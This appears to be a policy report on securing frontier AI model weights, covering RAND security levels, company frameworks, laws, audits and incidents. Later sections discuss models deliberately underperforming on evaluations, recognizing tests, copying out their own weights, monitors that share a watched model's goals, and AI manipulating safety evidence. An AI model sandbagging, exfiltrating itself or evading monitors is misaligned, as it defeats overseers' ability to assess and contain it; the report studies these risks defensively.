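The companies could avoid the deadlock with a different kind of promise, in which each agrees to reach SL4 by a certain date if the others sign the same promise. Signing takes little effort, and no company would have to build anything until its rivals had also signed. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The companies would still need a way to check that the others were doing the work.

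### Industry agreements

The agreements that companies have signed are much vaguer. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, developers promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased model weights, but they did not name a RAND security level or set an AI research threshold. A company could keep this promise by spending a little more on security each year. Google DeepMind nevertheless called the commitments an important step toward a collective effort.

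Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and suggests that standards organizations or auditors could start doing so voluntarily. This would help a company show that its security is strong, since an auditor could confirm it without revealing the details to competitors. The SL5 Task Force's draft could give auditors something specific to check, but companies are free to ignore it.

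OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for collective action among leading developers to control the pace of progress, and for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. Government involvement would also be useful because competitors that privately agree to slow down could violate competition law. An agreement on minimum security would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on pace.

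### Legal minimums in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but all three companies have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security.

Under the Code, a developer must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer should expect given its models' capabilities. This is similar to RAND's approach, and the attackers named in the Code roughly match OC3, the class that SL3 should stop. But the Code does not name a RAND level, and it has no AI research threshold at which the goal must extend to states. A developer with a model that automated AI research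 ought to expect state attackers, but it would have to make that judgment itself and defend it to regulators.

The Code also includes a version of the marginal-risk argument, since its security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google's rule or OpenAI's clause because a rival's private model does not trigger it, no matter how poorly the rival protects that model.

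California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act does not specify how strong this protection must be, such as by requiring a RAND security level. It also sets no AI research threshold, because it lets developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

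A company could therefore comply with the California act by accurately describing mediocre security. The act does make published promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This helps if a company has already promised strong security, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The public may not learn much about security from either set of rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both and names no class of attacker, though OpenAI may have given EU regulators a security goal in the fuller, unpublished version.

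### Federal proposals in 2026

US federal law sets no RAND level or AI research threshold for weight security, but leading developers increasingly call for national rules. In its October proposals, OpenAI says governments should require frontier developers, and the companies that host, deploy and use models, to secure the systems they control. A requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of acting first, because competitors would have to pay for security too.

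Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in November. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many organizations can build powerful AI, the risks depend heavily on how each of them does it. One example is whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A requirement matters because Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

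A federal law could also weaken existing protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act that he considered stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If a federal law replaced California's act without including its own rule on model weights, American developers would no longer even have to describe how they protect their weights.

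National rules also leave out foreign developers. If two of the three developers in the example were American and a federal law led both to adopt strong security, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 78 to 46 percent. It would fall to 14 percent only if the foreign developer adopted strong security too. How much the foreign developer's security matters depends on the thief. A criminal group could steal from whichever company was weakest, but a government that can already use an equally good domestic model has much less reason to steal an American one.

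## Securing weights before a model is known to have crossed a threshold

A developer learns what a model can do only by testing and using it, after training has produced the weights. If strong security begins only when a model is found to have crossed a threshold, the weights may already be worth stealing by then. Improving security afterward cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied.

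### Weights exist before the tests end

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and a thief could continue training it. Staff also start using a model before its release. For example, OpenAI first restricted GPT-6 Astra to limited internal use, then let more staff use it as a coding agent. A model that does AI research may be most valuable during this period, when only its developer has it.

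OpenAI promises in the introduction to its Preparedness Framework, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards." This promise does little to protect the weights of a model that the company is still testing. OpenAI's security requirements also apply before release, but only once the company has judged the model High or Critical.

Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI released Astra before the UK AI Security Institute had time to finish all its tests of how well people can monitor the model. Nearly three weeks later, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Neither problem affected the self-improvement rating, but a company could wait a long time for complete and final results.

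A model could steal its own weights while it is being tested. OpenAI gave Astra 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems and asked it to break into them. Astra succeeded with 10, including one of the three programs that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI has other barriers around this software, but a company with weaker barriers would risk a theft while testing whether the model was capable of one.

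If a developer pauses training of a dangerous model, the existing weights are as easy to steal as before. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer has to delete them, isolate them or protect them better.

### How long the weights stay exposed

The length of the gap depends on how long the security takes to build and how much warning the developer gets:

exposed time = building time − warning time

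Suppose an upgrade takes 12 months and the developer starts it 6 months before a model crosses the threshold. The weights are then exposed for 6 months. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model crosses after 3 months, and the weights are exposed for 9. The table also shows the chance of theft during the gap, using the 40 percent annual chance from the example with three developers.

| Building time | Warning | Exposed time | Chance of theft while exposed |
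|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 32% |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 6 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12% |

The last two rows describe a developer that has done the slow work in advance, as the SL5 Task Force proposes for SL5.

The example assumes that faster AI progress shortens the warning time but not the time needed to build the security measures. That assumption may be too pessimistic for software, since OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. It is more realistic for new buildings and specialized hardware, which some SL4 and SL5 measures require.

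### Thresholds that a model meets only in hindsight

Google's acceleration level 1 applies only after a model's use has sped up progress. A new model might be able to double the pace of research from its first day, but Google's staff would need to use it for some time before the effect became visible. Someone who stole the model on that first day would get the same capabilities.

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement involves a longer delay, because it is met only after progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm this and another year to build the necessary security, the weights would be without that security for 15 months after the acceleration began. If the pace held, OpenAI would make as much progress in that time as in 75 months (more than six years) at the 2024 rate.

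OpenAI's rule requiring it to halt development should prevent most of that progress, but the halt would begin only after the three months of confirmation. The model responsible for the acceleration would still be on OpenAI's servers during the halt, with whatever security the company had at the time.

Each company also has a test that could identify a dangerous model sooner: Google's automation level, OpenAI's superhuman research agent and Anthropic's expected doubling of progress. These tests are less certain than a measured speed-up, since a model may do well on set tasks but help little in practice. A measured speed-up is good evidence that earlier forecasts were right, but it comes too late to help a company decide when to start building its security.

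### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google tries to get earlier notice through what it calls early warning evaluations. Each test has an alert threshold, a score at which a model might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round of testing. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or lower the threshold.

An alert of this kind gives Google roughly as much warning as the time between two rounds of tests, or about three months if Google tested every three months. That might be enough to tighten access to the weights, but probably not to move from SL3 to SL4. Google also attaches its recommended security levels to the CCLs themselves, so an alert does not change the recommendation. To leave enough time for the move to SL4, Google would have to set the alert threshold much lower, which would cause more false alarms.

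Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's tests were supposed to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic later estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months (ln 6 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years). If effective computing power instead grew 35-fold every six months, the margin would last about three months.

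The buffer was also hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to show a sixfold margin, because it could not predict capabilities that confidently with its methods and had relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

In the same update, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, after taking extra time to draw out the models' abilities, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. More careful tests reduce the chance of missing a capability but can also delay the warning.

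### Preparing safeguards in advance

OpenAI has sometimes started work on safeguards before a model reached a threshold. When it announced its concerns about Astra, OpenAI recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

OpenAI is now preparing for models that reach the Critical level in biology, which Astra has not reached. It is developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse such a model. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, which helped it choose better tests and add to its list of possible safeguards.

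Such preparation can begin without waiting for a particular test score, which avoids one weakness of alert thresholds, but the preparation has no fixed deadline. OpenAI has not described similar preparations for Critical self-improvement.

OpenAI has also begun to organize protection by stage as well as by threshold. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containment in isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. If a company applied strict weight security to every frontier model from the start of training, it would not need to know which one was dangerous. But researchers would have to work under these restrictions even with models that turned out to be harmless.

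### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

A developer can also strengthen the security of a model's weights as soon as it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. An unclear evaluation result then leads to stronger protection, whereas it would leave the weights with weaker protection if the developer waited for proof that the model was dangerous.

A good reason to treat unclear results this way is that tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its test scores as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer attempts might reveal more. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests had left out some basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step, though the company thought the effect was probably small.

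A model might also hide its abilities. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it could. This is not evidence that Astra has done so on its own initiative, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have underperformed on purpose.

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4, which it released on May 22, 2025, under its ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards. It had not determined that the model needed these standards, but said that it could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for every earlier model, and that more study was necessary. It did rule out a need for ASL-4. The concern was that Opus 4 might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the decision did not depend on the model's ability to do AI research.

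The precaution was easier to take because Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since at least October 2024, when it published its planned controls. It had also made the standard easier to meet with version 2.2 of its policy, which excluded employees with sensitive access and took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. A company can therefore apply a standard early and still protect the weights less than it had originally planned.

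Anthropic similarly found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, though it concluded that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than that model. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Anthropic did most of what the AI R&D-4 threshold required without declaring that a model had crossed it. The required ASL-3 security was already in place, and the sabotage reports covered much of the same material as the required case about unintended goals.

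This is the closest precedent for taking precautions at an AI research threshold, but it added no protection against theft. Treating a model as if it had reached AI R&D-5, and so needed at least ASL-4 security, would have been far more expensive. Karnofsky's account of the pressure around that threshold suggests that Anthropic would have been reluctant to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

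OpenAI acted on similar uncertainty about cyberattacks in August 2026. On August 7, after a few days of evaluations, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had already restricted its research systems after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved in that break-in.

Besides strengthening its protection of the weights, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

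OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. If it had waited until then to strengthen protection, Astra's weights would have been less secure for another 25 days. At a 40 percent annual chance of theft, that adds a risk of about 3 percent. This is small, but the risk could be higher for a model that many states wanted, and it would be higher if the delay lasted months.

The weights existed before August 7, so the precaution shortened the gap but did not close it. Much of the new security was also not ready when OpenAI decided it was needed. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. When it confirmed the rating in September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

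It is hard to tell how much of the delay resulted from the Critical threshold. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its main training followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the company wanted more evidence that its models were well aligned before restarting its largest run. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have paused less and might have had fewer of the new controls ready when the test results came in.

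The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether such restraint will survive commercial pressure. The Astra case doesn't show whether it will, because OpenAI released the model within weeks and lost relatively little time.

Astra was a test of OpenAI's Critical rule for cybersecurity. In self-improvement, the company judged the model to be below even the High threshold. This difference matters because cyber capabilities can be demonstrated more quickly. In one evaluation, Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. No test that short could confirm a fivefold acceleration of research, because the acceleration must by definition last for months.

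The security upgrade was also fairly quick. A company can have encryption, access controls and isolated testing in place within weeks if it prioritizes them. Neither the Astra case nor the Opus 4 case shows how a company would respond if the missing protection took a year or more to build.

### Rulings on AI research thresholds in 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in self-improvement. The table lists this and other rulings from 2026.

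| Date | Model | Ruling on AI research | Effect on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4, but hard to rule out | None; ASL-3 was already in place |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | None from this ruling; OpenAI strengthened security because of the model's cyber capabilities |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | No significant end-to-end acceleration | None; Google's SL3 recommendation does not apply yet |
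| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | OpenAI's High security practices, which already applied |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High | None from this ruling |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on November 17. In that time, the company's best public model went from below High to High. OpenAI's staff probably saw the change coming before outsiders did, but 75 days is still much less than the six months of warning in the earlier example.

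The September results gave only a rough idea of how close Astra was to the threshold. Its 78 percent on the debugging test is equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 problems, and OpenAI did not publish the score it associates with High. If that score had been 80 percent, Astra would have reached it by solving one more problem.

OpenAI was also careful to call GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally deployed* model at High, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. If one did, its weights needed the same protection, but the public had no way of knowing.

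In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached High instead of avoiding the question. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and alignment checks, which Mowshowitz calls "not nothing" but does not expect to be enough when it matters most. OpenAI also strengthened its protection against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. The stronger protection makes it harder to copy a model's abilities without stealing the weights.

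The High rating required no new weight security, because GPT-6.2 Astra was also High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI calls the model's safeguards its strongest yet, but says it adopted them because of the dangers of misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model, not specifically because of the model's value for AI research.

The ruling puts more pressure on OpenAI to prepare for Critical, because OpenAI wanted to have made significant progress on security by the time a model reached High. Outsiders could now reasonably ask how much progress it has made and how long the rest will take.

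Ratings below a threshold deserve more doubt than ratings above it. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that recognizes a test might do worse on purpose, but it cannot solve problems that are beyond its ability. A High rating can still be wrong, for example if the model cheated or had seen the answers, but a developer can check for those problems more easily than it can detect hidden ability.

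### The cost of acting early and the cost of acting late

Securing weights early slows research that may not need the protection. OpenAI reported that its stricter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The 20 percent overhead for monitoring applies only to the computing power that runs the monitored models. If those models used half of the company's computing power, the overall overhead would be about 10 percent.

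Some of these burdens came from acting late. OpenAI had to pause jobs because its secure systems were not ready for them. If it had built those systems before the August evaluations, it would still have needed the engineering and monitoring, but it could have moved the work gradually and paused less of it.

Suppose a developer can adopt strong security now or wait six months for conclusive tests. In the example with three developers, strong security reduces the chance of theft over those six months by about 20 percentage points, from about 23 percent to 2.5 percent. The table shows how many months of its lead the developer would have to lose in a theft for early security to be worth the slowdown, assuming that theft of a model below the threshold does no harm.

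| Slowdown from strong security | Progress lost in six months | Break-even loss if the model has crossed the threshold | Break-even loss if there is an even chance that it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 1.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 15 months | 30 months |

If a theft would erase six months of the developer's lead, which is roughly how far Lohn thinks Chinese models trail American ones, a 10 percent slowdown would be worth accepting even if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold were only 50 percent. A 50 percent slowdown would not be worth accepting even if the developer were certain the model had crossed. A thief who used the model to speed up its own research could erase more than six months of the lead, which would justify a larger slowdown. The calculation also ignores harm to everyone except the developer,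 so it probably understates the case for acting early.

A company that tightens security before test results arrive can usually relax the rules if the model proves to be below the threshold, although it will not recover the lost time. If it waits and the weights are stolen, it cannot get them back. This favors precaution when the evidence is unclear. But if alarms are often false, staff might stop taking them seriously and managers might raise the threshold to avoid further false alarms.

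The case for acting early is strongest for preparation that does not disrupt research. A developer can design an isolated network, order hardware and test new tools while its researchers continue to work as before. It pays for the equipment and engineering early, but research does not slow down until it switches to the new system. Anthropic's prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" is an example.

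For SL4, this preparation probably has to start before any test gives a clear signal. If the upgrade takes a year or more and models can go from below a threshold to above it in 75 days, a developer that waits until it cannot rule out automated research will start too late. It has to rely on forecasts instead, and the companies themselves forecast short timelines. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and a two-year project started in December 2026 would not finish until December 2028.

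## Whether the levels can be reached and checked

Companies can reach SL3 largely with existing products and methods. SL4 also requires special hardware and slower ways of working, and nobody has yet shown that a company could do frontier AI research at SL5. It is hard to tell which level developers have reached, because there appears to be no public audit that places Google, Anthropic or OpenAI at SL3 or higher.

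### The work required for SL3 and SL4

To reach SL3, a company mainly has to reduce the number of ways to get at the weights. It gives fewer employees access and requires those who have it to use software that hinders copying. RAND also wants the company to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and to give an elite outside team the design and code of its systems and let the team attack them. These measures are expensive, but few of them depend on new technology.

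At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most important protections, which may change how it sets up its data centers. It also has to vet its investors, and its security team must be able to refuse compromises that other departments want.

Confidential computing, which protects data while it is in use, is one of the main technologies for SL4. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor. Commercial chipmakers also do not claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

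In its conclusions, RAND does not estimate the cost or building time of each level, but it warns that some SL5 work may take years. It generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next. But a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels right away.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even after an attacker has passed every other barrier. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits could prevent theft without significantly restricting normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work.

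Whether a security level can be reached depends largely on how much data a system has to send out. The table assumes a 2-terabyte model, four bytes of text per token, and a thief who can use the whole outbound data allowance undetected.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Text the system can send per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 22 billion tokens |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months | 2.2 billion tokens |
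| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 220 million tokens |

SL4 should stop what RAND calls OC4 operations, which last about a year. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would therefore not be enough on its own. The limit would have to be about 63 kilobytes per second for the theft to take a year, or lower if the thief could compress the file.

A popular chatbot may need to send out far more text than this, but a model that does AI research inside the company can keep most of its code and results on the internal network. Limits on outgoing data are therefore especially practical for such a model, as long as the company does not also sell access to it.

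### SL5 for research and for finished models

In 2024, RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the measures. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND left out measures that required novel research, so the main obstacle was development work. For example, it wanted a device that could run a model without releasing its weights, much as existing security modules use cryptographic keys without revealing them.

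Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard describes an SL5 research network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, isolated "weight enclaves" contain the machines that use the weights, and these machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. Experiments run by AI models take place outside the enclaves. Each enclave stays within one building, and any transfer too large for the enclave's data limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

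This design could prevent a company from training one model across several data centers, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data over a network. One idea in the draft, which the task force calls speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

Staff would also work under much stricter rules. The draft has five tiers of vetting. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart said US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and dividing up information as strictly as the government does would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that companies could persuade their best engineers to move to data centers in the desert.

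The task force has not settled whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. It also doesn't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links against states. The first version of the standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so a company that met all its requirements would still need many other controls.

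The size of the companies' software is another obstacle. IFP says the largest codebases at leading AI companies have up to billions of lines, far too many for people to check by hand. New facilities also depend on foreign suppliers. According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China might delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts.

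Facilities that only run finished models are easier to secure. RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 facilities of this kind uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND considers the design feasible now but recommends that companies and governments begin with detailed designs and prototypes, so it is still an untested proposal.

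An SL5 facility might protect a model that does AI research if the model sent its code to a separate network for experiments. But any successor trained on that network would have only the network's weaker security, so it could be stolen even if the current model were protected.

### Anthropic's security projects

Anthropic has published more than the other two companies about its attempts to prepare for the strongest attackers. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, one aim of the company's extreme-security prototype was to measure the effect on productivity. Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by May 15, 2026.

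Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 so it could put more people on general security improvements. Isolated networks are central to SL5, but Anthropic also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built the prototype and the inventory and had begun adding some of the controls to its real systems. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The project was also supposed to simulate physical security, but Anthropic prioritized other work over that part. Its public roadmap does not include a figure for lost productivity, though one would help settle how much strict security slows research.

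In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, to detect whether someone has replaced or altered the model. While developing it, the company began to sign all the text its models produce internally, which revealed one harmless error. The check does not prevent theft, since copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

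The general improvements may do more for security in the near term. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by July 1, 2027. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of machines it runs directly, because it is building more of its own facilities. Its deadline for keeping logs of development work and searching them with AI is January 1, 2027.

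These dates are late by Anthropic's own forecast that its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the examples it lists do not include the general security improvements. If both the forecast and the July target are accurate, a model could cross Anthropic's AI research threshold several months before those improvements are complete.

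### What level each developer has reached

Public statements give only a rough idea of each company's security:

- **Anthropic** has applied its ASL-3 protections since May 2025. Because these don't have to stop employees with sensitive access, they do not establish that the company has reached SL3.
- **Google DeepMind** has claimed to be at SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. In its current framework, Google adds that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, without publishing the results there.
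- **OpenAI** names no RAND level. OpenAI lists test attacks, penetration tests and outside audits among the ways it checks its controls.

Outside auditors do check OpenAI's security, but their audits don't show whether it has reached a particular security level. For a SOC 2 Type II report, for example, an auditor tests whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of time. Neither this report nor ISO 27001 certification requires ten experienced hackers to spend several months trying to steal the weights, so a company could pass both audits and still be well below SL3.

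The most specific outside estimate is now old. In May 2025, Thiergart said in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She said the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some developers were much lower. She based this on her contact with the companies and stressed that none of this information was public. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which even SL2 should prevent.

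### Security failures in 2026

The known failures at Anthropic in 2026 show how long a gap can last, though they did not involve stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

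The contractors could use the models but not copy them. Nobody took weights or customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip. If a similar gap had exposed the weights, someone copying one megabyte per second could have taken 1.8 terabytes in three weeks.

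Anthropic disclosed another failure in the same report. Filters against weapons misuse had been missing from some uses of the models for eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. Anthropic had rated the risk in this area as very low and had to revise the rating. The failure involved safeguards against misuse, not weight security, but a company could make the same mistake about weights if it assumed a control was working without checking.

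Publishing these failures makes Anthropic's reports more believable, though readers cannot tell what the company left out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it."

The lack of any known theft from these companies is only weak evidence that their weights are safe. RAND cites research that found a median of five years between an attacker discovering a previously unknown software flaw and someone else discovering it. A state that stole weights through such a flaw in 2026 might go undetected for years.

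### Attackers that use AI

RAND's experts judged in 2024 what attackers of each class could do, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes asking the two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network that it had hardened and planted no weaknesses in. Both models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help, and did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had never taken over the network.

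The median cost per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. RAND gives an OC2 attacker a budget of up to $10,000, enough for 59 attempts at that price.

The conditions favored the models. They ran without OpenAI's safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The result makes RAND's 2024 estimates for weaker attackers look too low, but it does not establish that a lone hacker could now defeat SL3, because the institute did not test the models against a company at a known RAND level. Ordinary users cannot switch off the safeguards, but someone who had stolen the weights could, and might then use the model to steal other models' weights.

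Cheap flaws also weaken RAND's use of several independent layers of defense. RAND reported that attackers could buy a previously unknown flaw for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Suppose a system has four layers and an attacker needs a new $250,000 flaw to get through each one. The total is $1 million, the entire budget of an OC3 operation. If AI reduces the price of a flaw to $2,500, the total falls to $10,000, which an OC2 attacker can afford.

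Defenders who use the same models have one advantage in that they can find and fix flaws in their own code before deploying it. The outcome depends partly on how quickly they install the fixes. RAND describes ransomware that was still spreading between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012.

Some protections, such as network isolation and physical security, depend less on how hard software flaws are to find. An attacker who finds a flaw easily still cannot send data out of a network with no outside connection, and still has to get past guards to reach the machines. These measures should hold up better against AI-assisted attackers, but they are among the slowest to put in place.

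AI therefore undermines RAND's lists of security measures more than the goals those measures are meant to achieve. A company that implemented the 2024 list for SL3 would need new tests against attackers who use AI models before assuming it could stop a ten-person criminal group today.

### Models that steal their own weights

A model that does AI research could also try to copy its own weights out. Google admits that RAND did not design its levels with such risks in mind, and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves measures specific to misaligned models for later versions.

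The existing levels are poorly suited to preventing theft by the model itself. RAND recommends that few people have access to the weights, but a company that automates its research might run thousands of copies of the model on the machines that hold the weights. Background checks and interviews do not work on a model. Unlike an ordinary thief, the model may also write some of the code that is supposed to contain it.

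Isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data remain useful if a company sets them up correctly, because they restrict both the people and the AI models inside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside company's test environment had an internet connection by mistake, so no model had to break through a barrier to get online.

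Anthropic plans to use AI to monitor its development work, but a monitor that is a copy of the model it watches might share any dangerous goals that model has and overlook the theft of the weights. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic warned that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider that it may have manipulated the evidence. That would include evidence about whether the weights are secure.

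Thiergart does not think containment could hold a superintelligent model indefinitely. In *Security*, she said it could still allow time to find better solutions by preventing the model from copying itself out immediately. A developer could test its containment of weaker models in a copy of the real network, with a file of random numbers in place of the weights. The developer could then ask the model to get the file out and see whether the barriers and alarms worked.

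### How an outsider could check a level

An outsider can check a company's security without publishing its defenses, because the public needs only the result. One method is to hire attackers with the resources of the relevant RAND class and have them try to steal a dummy file. The company would publish who ran the test, what it covered and whether the attackers succeeded, but would keep the route of any successful attack secret until it had fixed the problem.

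One failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. If attackers of a given class would succeed half the time, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so five failures would be good evidence that the true success rate is lower than half. At RAND's maximum budgets, five attempts would cost $5 million for SL3, $50 million for SL4 and $5 billion for SL5.

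Direct tests are therefore affordable for SL3, and perhaps for SL4, but not for SL5. Private testers also cannot legally blackmail an employee or tamper with a supplier's factory, as a state might. Thiergart suggested that the government support test attacks by its intelligence agencies, which know these methods best. For SL5, outsiders would also have to rely on inspecting the design and testing parts separately, for example by checking whether the hardware limits outgoing data.

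Another method is a confidential audit, in which an auditor sees the full details and publishes only the level, the systems covered, the date and any important exceptions. This requires a standard that different auditors would apply in the same way. RAND did not intend its lists of measures to serve as such a standard, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers.

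Several groups are now working on such standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency NIST published in July 2026, examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also held a workshop on the subject, with talks scheduled on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a framework from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. A finished SL3 standard would be especially useful because Google already recommends that level for models that accelerate research.

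RAND studied seven security compliance regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, as possible models for AI. The bodies that oversee these regimes include federal agencies and industry groups. Either could keep a company's defenses confidential, but an industry group might be more reluctant to fail one of its own members.

The draft SL5 standard is weaker on this point because it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a facility under its building requirements. That person knows the site well but works for the company that wants the approval, so an outside auditor would still have to confirm the result.

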